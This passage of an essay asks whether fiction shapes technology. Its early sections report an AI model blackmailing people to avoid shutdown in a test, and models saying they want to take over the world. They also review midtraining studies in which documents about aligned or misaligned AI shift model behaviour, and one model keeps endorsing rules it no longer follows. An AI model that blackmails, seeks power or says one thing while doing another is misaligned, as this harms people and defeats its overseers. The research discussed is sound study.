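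Anthropic's own post mentioned the gap only indirectly, which made it easy to omit. Anthropic wrote that its later training "wasn't making it worse" but "also wasn't making it better", as quoted in Futurism's *Blame Game*. Futurism sceptically presented the announcement as a company blaming humanity for its product. The economics blog Marginal Revolution drew the opposite lesson in *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026), that a positive view of the world has never been more valuable to society.

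### The case against blaming stories

The most detailed criticism is a forum post, *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, which uses "hyperstition" to mean the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. The post accepts that models imitate characters from their training text, but argues that Anthropic claimed much more than it had shown. The model might have copied human blackmailers, such as a disgruntled employee in a novel. The test's plot also pointed towards blackmail, because an affair that turns up in the inbox just before the shutdown has no other obvious purpose. Later training might even have given the model a weak drive for power. Training on many good stories could have overwhelmed any of these causes, so the improvement doesn't show which one was responsible.

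A commenter replied that the stories still show that expectations from pretraining matter, and that this makes Anthropic's explanation plausible. I think both are right. The experiments are good evidence that a model's background expectations influence what it does in unfamiliar situations, but they give little reason to think those expectations came from films and novels.

One detail in the same post suggests that fiction was not the only source. The post quotes three Anthropic researchers who observed that AI assistants, early in the later stage of their training, sometimes say they want to take over the world to make more paperclips. The paperclip idea comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used to explain the risks of AI, so the models presumably got it from writing about safety.

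The critic also worries about who gets the blame. Authors could not have known that developers would train models on their stories, and a company that trains a dangerous model is responsible for it whatever the model learned from. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a similar view. It argues that one more story matters very little among the thousands that already exist, and that if bad examples turn out to matter, companies should clean their data, since nobody could stop the whole world from discussing the subject.

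A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, about one part in four million of the text that Tice and colleagues used to train their models. But a famous story takes up more of the training text than its own length, because thousands of people summarise, quote and argue about it. If fiction does influence models, *The Terminator* probably has more influence than any new novel could.

### Replications and stress tests

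In March 2026 a team at OpenAI repeated part of Tice's experiment on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini (*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*). After ordinary pretraining, they trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good documents, another on the same amount of the bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. They left out safety training so that it would not hide the documents' effect.

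On Tice's own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On tests of conversational behavior, the copies trained on good and bad documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. Good documents helped more on the blackmail test, but bad documents helped more on another. On tasks where the models acted as agents, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

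OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make misbehaviour more prominent to the model, so that it later learns good behaviour more efficiently. Tice similarly explains why the model given bad examples unexpectedly improved. If OpenAI is right, a story about a treacherous AI might sometimes be as useful in training as one about a loyal AI, and models do not simply copy the characters.

Anthropic found that the benefits of its constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good answers, while OpenAI found that most of the effect disappeared. The results may not conflict, because Anthropic's documents described the character of one model and its reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI used scenarios about other AIs and rewarded correct reasoning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found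 that two models with the same later training could adopt different values, depending on which principles the earlier documents described.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily later training can undo such an effect, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. In its invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. One model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter and then on 8,192 examples in which both methods gave the same answer. When the methods later gave different answers, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) favouring the cheaper crew. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed it in conversation.

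Documents also did little to make models follow rules that later examples never demonstrated. The largest model followed two such rules 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. Baines and colleagues mostly trained each version once, and think AI companies may have better methods than the public ones they used.

Their documents were not stories, so they are only indirect evidence about fiction. Background text seems to matter most in situations that later training doesn't cover, which agrees with Anthropic's view that a gap in training let the old expectations persist. If so, a small amount of clear training should be able to override a great deal of fiction about machines, whether evil or good.

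### Fiction written as training data

Some people have nevertheless started to write stories for models to learn from. Aaron Silverbook, who runs the Hyperstition AI project, raised money for this on a page titled *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, and reported spending $5,000 towards about a billion tokens. The first result was 5,000 AI-generated novels. Silverbook explains in *Silicon Morality Plays* that most of them retell existing plots, because models are bad at ending a story at the right point when they invent the plot. The new *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, gives Huck a helpful AI companion that does not turn evil later in the story.

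The next collection avoided AI characters. If training text has already taught models that AIs go bad, stories about a new kind of being might get around that association. The project generated 40,000 stories about benevolent, angel-like creatures in settings such as ancient Egypt and the Great Depression. Each story illustrated three principles from Anthropic's constitution. Some principles were hard to dramatise, such as minimising existential risk, for which the obvious antagonist was "Doctor Apocalypse", according to *Special Persona Training*. Researchers would then tell a model that it was one of the angel-like creatures.

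Tice and colleagues tested both collections in the closest thing to an experiment on fiction alone, although AI wrote the stories. Neither collection did nearly as well as the synthetic documents about AIs in dangerous situations. The model trained on the angel stories gave fewer misaligned answers than the unfiltered baseline when the researchers told it that it was one of the creatures, but it had also trained on filtered text.

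Tice and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the poor results. Much of a story is scenery, plot and other characters, so it contains less information per token about how an AI should behave. The synthetic documents resembled the test questions much more closely than the stories did. Finally, the model may be too small to apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes choice. Anthropic's larger models did benefit from stories unrelated to blackmail, which fits this last explanation.

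*Special Persona Training* reports that dense, repetitive statements that the angels are always good seemed to work better than stories, and its author became more pessimistic about using fiction to give an AI a character. The stories were "far too repetitive for human enjoyment" but probably not repetitive enough for training. If training generally needs more repetition than readers enjoy, text meant to influence models should be different from text meant for readers.

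Human writers still contribute stories for training AI. The forum LessWrong collects fiction about well-behaved AI and asks authors of new stories to waive their copyright or let anyone train aligned AI on them. A competition called Hyperstition for Good chose six winning stories, which Compassion Aligned Machine Learning's *Selected Stories* offers to researchers as a dataset. Six stories could hardly affect a model unless developers repeated them many times in training or used them as examples for generating more.

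Stories that developers generate in bulk may also contain messages they did not ask for. The blogger Gwern, quoted in the Hacker News thread *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, said that many entries in Hyperstition AI's 2026 contest for AI-written fiction could be read as allegories about powerless AIs that deserve more autonomy, and that most of the judges had not noticed this while reading. Nobody has tested whether a model would learn anything from such allegories. But a company that trains its next model on stories by its last one would need to check for these messages as well as whether the AI characters behave well.

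## Does fiction commissioned to steer technology work?

A developer who commissions stories to train an AI system can test the system afterwards. Companies, armies and charities commission fiction hoping to change what engineers design, what officers prepare for or what the public wants, but they rarely check whether it did. Turney found that such projects typically end in a proposition or a provocation, sometimes with a designed object. People may find these useful, but it is hard to say later what they changed.

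### Science fiction prototyping

Science fiction prototyping means writing short stories about a planned technology, usually within an organisation, to explore its uses and effects. Brian David Johnson developed the method at the chip maker Intel in the late 2000s. In 2010 he became the company's first futurist, according to Scientific American's *Intel Futurist Discusses Data's Secret Life*. Fast Company Middle East traces the idea to his attempts to explain watching television over the internet to a public that could not yet picture it.

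A new chip takes seven to ten years to get from concept to shipping and may then have another fifteen years of product life, so Intel's designers have to plan for uses that don't exist yet. Callaghan (2015) explains in *Turning Science-Fiction Into Science-Fact* that engineers' education had taught them to think in small, structured steps. Intel therefore asked them to write stories about the technologies they were working on.

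Johnson's method has five steps. Suppose a company is planning a hearing aid that records conversations and whispers reminders to people with failing memories.

1. Pick the science and build a world. Joan, who is 79 and forgetful, lives alone in 2035.
2. Introduce the scientific inflection point, when the technology enters that world. Joan's son gives her the hearing aid, which tells her who her visitors are and what they talked about last time.
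3. Consider the ramifications for people. Joan manages without a daily carer, but her friends stop confiding in her when they learn that the device records them.
4. Identify the human inflection point, when somebody changes because of the technology. Joan plays back an evening she has forgotten and hears her son discussing the sale of her house. She starts taking the hearing aid out when he visits.
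5. Reflect on what the story has taught. The engineers might add a light that shows when the device is recording, and they would have to decide who may listen to the recordings.

A full prototype is ten or twelve pages long. Most of it is story, with a short account of the real research at the start and a reflection at the end.

An engineer could think of the recording light without inventing Joan. The method is worth the time if people who write stories notice more problems, or notice them earlier, than people who spend the same afternoon making a list. Callaghan, who promotes the method, offers examples but doesn't make that comparison.

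Johnson presented the first of these stories, "Nebulous Mechanisms", in Barcelona in 2009. It is about Jimmy, a robot that imitates human irrationality. The story builds on a technical paper, co-written by Callaghan, about giving service robots several personas so that they explore unfamiliar places better. Intel later invited the public to help design a real household robot called Jimmy. Since the story drew on existing research, its clearest contribution was the robot's name and character.

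A 2010 story set in 2048 describes egg-shaped pods in which children learn from artificial teachers. Callaghan shows a mock advertisement for the pod as the "specification" and ImmersaVU, a commercial immersive display, as the "real product". The product lacks the fictional pod's superintelligent teachers and quantum processor. His last example is a Chinese fashion company, Sunfed, which based a long coat on Frankenstein's monster and a cape on Harry Potter. Its president praised science fiction as a source of ideas but admitted, as few other advocates do, that not every such prototype works.

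Callaghan says that stories test ideas, whereas an old book of inventions did not. The book included both Telenet, an early data network, and an egg-shaped Japanese machine that washed people in fifteen minutes using small rubber balls. But a story can test an idea only against what its writer can imagine, so a writer who liked the machine could easily have invented a family who liked it too. *Decontextualising 'Science fiction prototyping'* (Ernst, 2022) describes the method's "experiment" as a thought experiment that a group carries out together to find something marketable as new. If that is the goal, a company could judge the method by its sales, but it would need to know what it would have sold without it.

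### The Milan survey

Zoccarato, Lettieri and colleagues (2024) surveyed employees about these methods in *Taking Science Fiction seriously*, but 92% of the people in the analysis said their company had never used them. The researchers, most of them at the Politecnico di Milano, shared the questionnaire on LinkedIn and received 480 responses, of which 269 were complete. They analysed the 194 from people who had been at their company for at least two years. Of these people, 94% were Italian and 70% liked science fiction.

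The questions were therefore about what people thought they would do. Employees who believed respected colleagues would find science fiction activities interesting expected the activities to be more useful. Those who expected the activities to be useful also expected to get ideas from them. People were somewhat more willing to share ideas if their company encouraged new thinking, but company rules made no detectable difference.

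The strongest link, between usefulness and getting ideas, may not be very informative because the two sets of statements were so similar. One was about whether the activities could help people think innovatively, and the other about whether they would help people think about future technology. Two of the three statements about getting ideas are also identical as printed in the paper.

Zoccarato and colleagues studied what makes employees willing to take part, a reasonable question since Johnson expected his engineering colleagues to "kick me out of the lab" when he told them about his stories. They acknowledge that they couldn't test whether the methods lead to better products, because the companies they studied had not used them. They do name companies that have. The hardware chain Lowe's used the method for its Holoroom, named after the holodeck in *Star Trek*, and Cisco used it to explore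 data security. These examples show that large companies are willing to pay for such stories, but not whether the companies benefited.

### Writers in the French army

In 2019 a French defence report proposed a "red team", a military term for people who play the enemy, of four or five science fiction writers. Their hypotheses were to be "likely to upset the capability plan", as quoted in Euronews' *French army turns to science fiction writers to imagine future threats* (2019). This aim is unusually testable because someone with access to the plan, which sets out what the armed forces need, could compare the versions from before and after the writers' work.

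Red Team Defense presented its last scenarios in June 2023. *Le programme Red Team de l'armée française* (Michaud, 2025) describes the public ones, which are set between 2030 and 2060. In one, stateless pirates attack a space elevator in French Guiana. In another, hackers take over weapons that soldiers control through a neural interface. In a third, enemy drones shaped like mosquitoes drain suits that harvest energy from soldiers' body heat and movement. The army allowed two scenarios a year to be public and kept most of the rest secret.

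Officers in the Blue Team compared the writers' stories with military reality and worked out what they meant for the armed forces. Scientists in the Purple Team checked whether the stories were plausible. One organiser, Nicolas Minvielle, said the writers had to imagine situations in which French forces lose. Fayet and Férey (2023), in *Imagining Beyond the Imaginary*, see such exercises as a way around the military hierarchy. An officer who would hesitate to criticise a superior's plan can more easily discuss how a fictional enemy defeats it. This could be a benefit even if the stories are poor, but a war game might provide it too.

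According to The Connexion's *French sci-fi writers imagine future wars so the army can prepare*, the armed forces ministry wanted the writers to come up with ideas that soldiers would not have thought of. No public account seems to connect a scenario to a particular order, purchase or change of plan, though secrecy could explain this. Université PSL coordinated the programme, and its *A Final Season for Red Team Defense* claims only that the programme encouraged unconventional thinking and helped the armed forces prepare for uncertainty.

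Emmanuel Chiva started the programme as head of the defence innovation agency, and by its last season he was in charge of arms procurement. If a scenario impressed him, he could act on it, much as Reagan could after *WarGames*. But he also knew the army's plans and worries in detail, so even he might find it hard to say which of his decisions came from a story.

The army's own ideas may also have gone into the stories. Officers told the writers about the problems they faced, and the writers sometimes saw confidential documents. After two years one writer said, "I speak their language now", which is a drawback in someone hired for an outsider's view. Michaud adds that most of the technologies in the stories already existed in popular fiction. The energy-saving suits resemble the ones desert people wear in Frank Herbert's *Dune*, and another scenario, about people who live in virtual bubbles,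 strongly recalls *Snow Crash*. The organisers ran what Minvielle called "detox" sessions to reduce Hollywood's influence on the writers.

Michaud also points out that these stories are meant to prevent what they describe. If an attack never happens, that doesn't show that a story worked, because most imagined attacks never happen anyway. He worries that the scenarios could waste commanders' time or give enemies ideas, and he asks whether some might be decoys.

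In *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting*, Sangar (2025) thinks the main effect may be on the public. In the story about virtual bubbles, civilian institutions are powerless and the army restores a shared reality by dismantling the bubbles. Sangar argues that such plots make people more willing to accept a larger political role for the armed forces. The book of first-season scenarios was a bestseller praised by the press, so the stories did reach people. But his evidence covers only the content of the stories and their reception in the media, not readers' opinions before and after reading them.

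Other armed forces have similar projects. Sangar mentions the American military's SciTech Futures programme and stories published by Britain's defence laboratory. Worldcrunch's *Why The World's Military Leaders Are Drafting Science Fiction Writers* describes a German project in which a team led by the literary scholar Jürgen Wertheimer instead read existing novels for signs of coming conflict. This approach is easier to check than the French scenarios, because a team can name a region in advance and wait to see whether fighting breaks out there.

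### Project Hieroglyph

Neal Stephenson wanted writers to produce plans that engineers would be eager to carry out. In his 2011 essay *Innovation Starvation*, he complained that the United States had lost the ability to get big things done. When he said so at a conference, Michael Crow, the president of Arizona State University, told him that the writers were the ones slacking off. The university set up the Center for Science and the Imagination, whose Project Hieroglyph paired writers with scientists and engineers.

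Project Hieroglyph takes its name from the idea that a few fictional inventions, such as Asimov's robots, work like hieroglyphs, simple symbols that everyone in a field recognises. Engineers who share one can work towards the same goal without a long explanation. The project's anthology came out in 2014. Stephenson's story in it is about a steel tower twenty kilometres high, and he worked out the design with a structural engineer.

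Nobody has built the tower, but twelve years is too short for that to prove much. A better early sign would be engineers using one of the stories as a common reference, as they did with the *Minority Report* interface, though there is no obvious example. Project Hieroglyph chose its symbols in advance, whereas the famous ones became symbols because many people had already read or watched the stories they came from.

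### Prizes and sponsored creators

More recent sponsors have aimed at the general public. They include AI companies that want hopeful stories and campaigners who want worrying ones. The table uses the organisers' own figures.

| Competition | Money | Who is behind it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Vision XPRIZE, 2026 | $3.5 million | XPRIZE, Google and Range Media Partners, with Salesforce and other sponsors | Short films or trailers about a hopeful future with technology |
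| AI Film Award, January 2026 | $1 million | The 1 Billion Followers Summit in Dubai, with Google | Films made with Google's AI tools, on one of two themes, one of them an optimistic future |
| Superintelligence Imagined, 2024 | $70,000 | Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk | Works in any medium that explain superintelligence to newcomers |

XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* justifies the largest of these prizes by listing *Star Trek* devices that later became real. Moonshots' *An invitation from befores & afters*, an advertisement for the award ceremony, says that "the future almost always arrives first as a story" and gives the submarine as an example, but Fulton's submarine came about seventy years before Verne's fictional one.

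*The Gifted*, by a film-maker who calls himself Jeff Synthesized, won the Future Vision XPRIZE. According to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), he developed it alone, and it beat more than 2,500 other entries. In the film, an eleven-year-old boy recreates his dead mother's voice in code, and the result spreads through the town's networks and quietly looks after everyone. The film-maker received $100,000, and another $2.5 million will go towards a full-length film.

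The Future of Life Institute originally offered five prizes worth $50,000 in total for its contest *Superintelligence Imagined*. It added $20,000 for Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom*, a short film about television writers who have to make a superintelligence their villain. The organisers say they hoped to get people who were new to the idea of superintelligence to think seriously about it. A later contest, Keep the Future Human, invited works based on an essay of the same name that argues against building AI that could replace people. Its suggestions included a comic book and a "tycoon-style" game about how society handles superintelligence.

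Some funders also pay online creators directly, as the Future of Life Institute does through its Digital Media Accelerator. Most of the videos are explainers rather than fiction, so even good evidence about them would be little help in judging whether stories work.

### Is it worth the money?

Supporters of commissioning fiction argue that the right stories are scarce and cost little. Fortune (2026) presents XPRIZE's founder, Peter Diamandis, as trying to change the narrative in a genre that leans towards dystopia. Campaigners instead see a shortage of stories that show how a capable AI might realistically escape control, although killer robots are common on screen.

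Neither side has shown that hopeful AI stories are scarce. Brewer and colleagues looked for a count of friendly and menacing AI stories and found none. Even if gloomy stories do dominate, that may be because audiences prefer them. Bujold remarked that fiction rewards drama, and a future in which everything works leaves the characters with little to do. A sponsor who pays for more hopeful films still can't make people choose them over frightening ones.

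The argument about cost is stronger. Meta's Reality Labs lost as much as the whole Future Vision prize about every hour and a half in 2025. If the prize had one chance in a thousand of speeding up a technology enough to be worth $10 billion, its expected value would be $10 million, about three times what it cost. At one chance in a million, its expected value would be $10,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and the calculation leaves out unwanted effects. *The Day After*, for example, seems to have strengthened Reagan's belief in deterrence, which its director did not intend.

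In the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues pooled, stories designed to persuade worked about as well as entertainment, though the two mostly covered different topics. This weakens the common objection that audiences resist stories with a message. But a commissioned film, unlike one shown in a laboratory, has to attract viewers, and many of them may already agree with it, as the Edinburgh audience for *The Age of Stupid* did.

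Sponsors also tend to choose futures that suit them. Google says it wants to inspire people through "the power of storytelling (and AI tools like Google Flow)", so the competition also promotes its products. XPRIZE (2026) announced four judges, including a Google vice president and Stephenson, who doesn't speak for the company. Nothing suggests that Google picked the winner, but the winning story's benevolent intelligence, which runs through a whole town's networks, suits a company that sells AI. A different writer could have told the same story as a warning about surveillance. The campaigners' contests have the same problem, since the Future of Life Institute chose judges who were leaders in the science and communication of AI risks. An entry arguing that the risks are exaggerated would presumably not have won.

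After complaints about the judging and the content of some video entries, XPRIZE removed some of the videos from its YouTube playlist and promised to take an active part in the final judging, which a partner had been managing.

Organisers mostly count how many people took part or watched. Moonshots advertised more than 30,000 registrations for this prize and a separate software competition, and 1,500 seats at the ceremony. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to improve on this for YouTube channels about AI safety. They estimated the minutes watched per dollar spent, then adjusted the total using their own ratings of the audience and the message. This is a sensible way to compare channels, but it doesn't measure whether viewers changed their minds.

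XPRIZE became known for prizes whose results anyone could check. In 2004 it paid $10 million to the first private team to fly a piloted spacecraft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. The Future Vision judges assessed short films or trailers, written treatments and the finalists' live pitches, but they chose the winner before anyone had made the full-length film or shown it to an audience.

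## How could the influence of fiction be measured?

Measuring a story's influence means estimating what would have happened without it, which requires a comparison. The usual list of fulfilled predictions doesn't include one. Sponsors of hopeful films could make such a comparison by giving free tickets to people chosen at random, then questioning everyone a year later, with or without a ticket. They would learn more from this than from counting viewers. Researchers also have several other ways to make the estimate.

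### Counting hits

Suppose a novelist writing around 1950 described 100 devices in her books, and people were using 30 of them by 2020. An admirer's list of those 30 would look impressive, but it would leave out the 70 that nobody has built.

Even the success rate of 30% means little by itself, because people also built many things that no novelist had described. A researcher could go through engineering magazines, patent applications and newspapers from 1950 and collect 300 devices that people already hoped for but no well-known story included. Suppose 84 of these, or 28%, existed by 2020.

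| Devices people had imagined by 1950 | Built by 2020 | Not built | Share built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that appear in the novels | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 300 that appear in no well-known story | 84 | 216 | 28% |

People built a larger share of the devices in the novels, by two percentage points. With lists this short, the gap has a standard error of about five points, so there is no sign that the novels mattered. If people had built only 30 of the other 300, the gap would be 20 points, far more than chance would normally produce. Even then, the novelist may have picked devices that engineers already thought feasible. To check this, the researcher could ask engineers to rate how close each device was to being feasible, using only the technical literature of 1950, and then compare devices with the same rating.

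The people judging what counts as a hit also need strict rules and shouldn't know which devices come from fiction. A "flat screen that shows the news" could be a tablet, a television or an airport display, and an admirer of the story will count whichever appears first as a hit.

### Choosing at random who gets the story

A randomised experiment measures the average effect of a particular story on the people who took part. Researchers can pick at random which people see a film, but they can run the cleanest version of the experiment on language models, by training one copy with the stories and one without.

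The number of people a study needs depends on the size of the effect. Each of two equal groups needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. An effect of 0.2 requires 15.68 ÷ 0.04, or about 390 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number, so an effect of 0.1 requires about 1,570.

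People also drop out of studies. Howell's study of *The Age of Stupid* kept only 43% of its filmgoers for 15 months. The table shows how many people a study would have to recruit if it lost the same proportion.

| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group at the end | People per group at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 910 |
| 0.11, the average in field experiments on stories | 1,300 | 3,000 |
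| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,630 |

Most experiments on fiction about the future are far too small by this standard. With about 25 people per group, the Telenoid experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 or larger. Marozzo and colleagues had 204 students in two groups, enough to detect an effect of about 0.4. But their main result was a difference in effect between STEM students and others, which takes a larger sample to detect. Even if half the students studied STEM, detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 1,570 people per group, four times as many as detecting an overall effect of 0.2.

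Howell had no control group because, she explains, it would have been difficult to recruit people like the film's audience who would promise not to see it for 15 months. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving free tickets to a random half of their volunteers and letting everyone choose whether to see the film. If the tickets raise the share who see it by 25 percentage points, the difference between the two groups will be only a quarter of the film's effect on the people who went because of the ticket. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations on those people would appear as a difference of 0.05, which takes about 6,300 volunteers per group to detect. That is too many for most universities to recruit but few for a streaming service, which could recommend a film to a random half of its customers.

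The follow-up should come months later and record what people do. Behaviour towards a technology that does not exist yet is hard to observe, but researchers can simulate the technology. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, call experiments on future technologies "science fiction science". They concede that the method faces serious threats to its validity, and consider limiting the kinds of technology it covers and using more immersive methods.

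A study of household robots could combine these ideas. Researchers would randomly assign 3,000 people to watch one of several films with a helpful domestic robot or one of several without, so that the result would not depend on a single film. Six months later, some participants would spend an afternoon in a flat with a robot that a hidden person controlled. The researchers would record whether people let it into the bedroom or trusted it with medicine. They would question some participants only at the end, because a survey can itself change behaviour. Howell thinks her ten-week questionnaire may have prompted some people to act.

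An experiment on individuals leaves out the conversations that surround a popular film, but an experiment that assigns whole communities to different stories includes some of them. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck ran one in Rwanda, where some communities listened for a year to a radio soap opera about reconciliation and others to one about health. The reconciliation drama changed what listeners thought their neighbours considered normal more than it changed their own beliefs.

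Experiments of this size also can't show how stories affect the few people whose decisions matter most, because three thousand volunteers are unlikely to include a future rocket entrepreneur or defence minister. Researchers could recruit engineering students or junior officials, but the average result would still hide a film's influence if it completely changed one person's career and didn't affect anyone else.

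### Polling before and after

Comparing two national polls shows how much public opinion changed between them, but not what caused the change. Polls can also miss a film's effect because most people don't see the film. If 20% of the public see it and support for some policy rises by five percentage points among them, national support rises by only one point.

If a film shifted national opinion by one percentage point, polls of ordinary size would probably miss it. On an evenly divided question, a poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two such polls has a standard error of about 2.2 points, more than twice the film's effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, pollsters would have to question about 39,000 people before the film and as many again after it. Roughly two-fifths of Americans watched *The Day After*, so even if it had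 shifted its viewers by five points, national opinion would have moved by only about two. When polls of ordinary size find no change after a film, that is evidence against a mass conversion but not against a modest effect.

Questioning the same people before and after a film's release removes much of the noise, since most people give similar answers both times. Suppose a panel has 3,000 members, 600 of them see the film, and the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.8. The difference in average change between viewers and non-viewers then has a standard error of about 1.4 points, small enough to detect a five-point shift.

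People who choose to see a film may differ from those who don't, and the news affects both groups. A study of a big film about a rogue AI could start before the first trailer, so that publicity could not have changed people's first answers. It could also ask about a danger the film never mentions, to check whether the film made viewers more anxious in general, which may explain the increased concern in Norwich. If the film opened a month later in a neighbouring country, a second panel there would show how international news affected opinion without the film.

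### Brazilian soap operas

Economists have used differences in access to television as a natural experiment, since factors outside viewers' control bring a story to some places before others. The best example is about births in Brazil, not technology.

Rede Globo, a Brazilian network founded in 1965, gained a near-monopoly on making novelas, the evening soap operas that most Brazilians watched. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) analysed 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one. Real families were much larger, though the total fertility rate fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. The government had no policy of reducing births, and for a time it banned advertising for contraceptives.

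Globo's signal reached different parts of the country in different years. La Ferrara and colleagues used the location and range of its transmitters to work out which of 3,475 areas could receive it in each year. They compared the change in births in areas that had gained the signal with the change in areas that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of permanent differences between areas and of anything that affected the whole country at once, but not of local changes that coincided with the signal's arrival.

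Globo coverage reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or about 5%, according to the version of the study published in 2012, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012). An extra 1.6 years of schooling had a similar effect. Coverage accounted for about 7% of the overall decline in fertility, and its effect was larger among poorer and less educated women. In the 2008 version, the effect was insignificant for women under 25 and largest for women aged 35 to 44, which suggests that women stopped having children earlier rather than starting later.

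Two facts make it less likely that Globo went first to places where births were about to fall anyway. Governments often handed out broadcasting licences as political favours, and births in an area did not start to decline before the signal arrived. La Ferrara and colleagues also found that a signal in neighbouring areas had no effect on local births.

It is harder to show that the stories had an effect, rather than just access to television. The most striking evidence comes from baby names. In areas with Globo, there was a 33% chance that the 20 most popular names included that of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. Births also fell more after novelas about social mobility, and among women close in age to the heroines. SBT, a rival network that relied on imported programmes, had no significant effect on births. This comparison is weaker evidence, because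 a second channel may change how a household spends its evenings less than a first one does.

The study measures what happened once a place could receive the programmes, so it includes the effects of conversation among neighbours, which laboratory experiments miss. But the heroines showed a way of life that viewers could adopt at once, whereas people who admire a fictional spacecraft can't build one themselves.

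### *16 and Pregnant*

The MTV series *16 and Pregnant*, which began in 2009, followed American teenagers through the end of pregnancy and the first months of motherhood. Although it was reality television, the dispute about its effects is a useful warning to anyone who wants to study a fictional film or series in the same way.

In *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* (2014), Kearney and Levine compared teenage births in television markets where MTV's *16 and Pregnant* had more and fewer viewers. Since places that liked the show might differ in other ways, they used MTV's ratings from before it began to predict how popular it would be in each market. They estimated that the show reduced teenage births by 4.3% over the following 18 months, which was 24% of the decline in that period. They also found that it increased searches and tweets about birth control and abortion.

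The economists David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner reproduced every result but disagreed about what caused the decline. The method assumes that, without the show, births in markets with many and few MTV viewers would have followed parallel trends. The critics argued that the trends had already diverged. From about 2007, births in places that watched more MTV were falling faster than elsewhere among Hispanic teenagers and more slowly among black teenagers. When the critics allowed the recession to affect ethnic groups differently, the show's estimated effect shrank. They also repeated the analysis with false, earlier start dates for the show, and sometimes found an apparent reduction in births.

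Kearney and Levine (2016) replied in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* that the trends were parallel in the years they had used, 2005 to 2010. Kearney and Levine (2018) added in *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)* that white teenagers, whose trends did look parallel, accounted for much of the effect. They thought the critics had included so many extra variables that almost nothing was left for the show to explain.

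Their own test is less reassuring than they suggest. They pretended that the show had started at the beginning of 2008 and got an estimate of −1.3, with a standard error of 1.7, against −3.6 for the real show. The −1.3 is statistically insignificant, as they say, but its margin of error runs from about −4.6 to 2.0, which includes −3.6.

Kearney and Levine also reprint part of the critics' 2016 table, which uses a more flexible model and includes 18 imaginary start dates. The model's estimate for the real show is −1.6. The estimates for three of the imaginary dates are further from zero. Two of these show a fall in births, and Kearney and Levine point out that the data for both begin in 1999. They don't discuss the third, which shows a rise. The 18 periods overlap, so they are not independent tests, but a method that finds effects this large for imaginary start dates is not precise enough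 to settle the question.

The two sides also disagree about how the show could have influenced viewers. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner, in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, found no positive link between the show and searches or tweets once they included periods without new episodes. Kearney and Levine stand by their analysis and point to the many viewers who tweeted that watching the show made them want to use birth control.

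Kahn-Lang and Lang (2019), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*, use the dispute to explain what such a study has to justify. Researchers should say why the two groups differed to begin with, and why the same cause would not also make their trends differ. Parallel trends beforehand are encouraging but don't guarantee that the trends would have stayed parallel. A test that finds no difference between the earlier trends may also be too weak to detect one.

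Kahn-Lang and Lang also show that "the same trend" can mean several things. Suppose the share of people who do something rises from 80% to 82% in a comparison group, and the group that gets the story starts at 50%. If both groups would have gained the same number of points without the story, the second would have reached 52%. If instead a tenth of those not yet doing it would have started, as in the comparison group, it would have reached 55%. If the share ended at 54%, the story either raised it by two points or lowered it by one, depending on an assumption that the data can't settle.

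### Magazines, broadcasts and release dates

A study of technology would need fiction that reached some places earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their interest in technology.

National magazine circulation figures would be of little use for measuring fiction's influence, though they are tempting because Gernsback thought that his young readers would make the predictions come true. *From the Pulps to the Stars* (Reinecke, 2011), a study of American science fiction magazines from 1923 to 1973, found that popular science first made room for the genre. If magazine sales rose before patents did, an earlier enthusiasm for science could therefore have caused both.

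Local figures could be more useful if something disrupted the supply of magazines. In 1957 the American News Company, then the largest magazine distributor in the United States, closed down, and several science fiction magazines folded soon afterwards. A researcher with distribution records could compare how many children from towns that depended on the company later became engineers with how many did from towns that had another supplier. Newsstands would also have lost popular science and hobby magazines, so the study would have to separate the effect of losing fiction from that of losing non-fiction.

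Broadcast coverage resembles the Brazilian case more closely. After NBC cancelled *Star Trek* in 1969, local stations bought the repeats and began showing them at different times. But stations that bought them early probably served audiences that already liked science fiction, and Kearney and Levine faced the same problem with MTV. Hills could help because they block signals regardless of the audience's tastes. The economist Benjamin Olken used them to study how television and radio affected community life in Indonesia.

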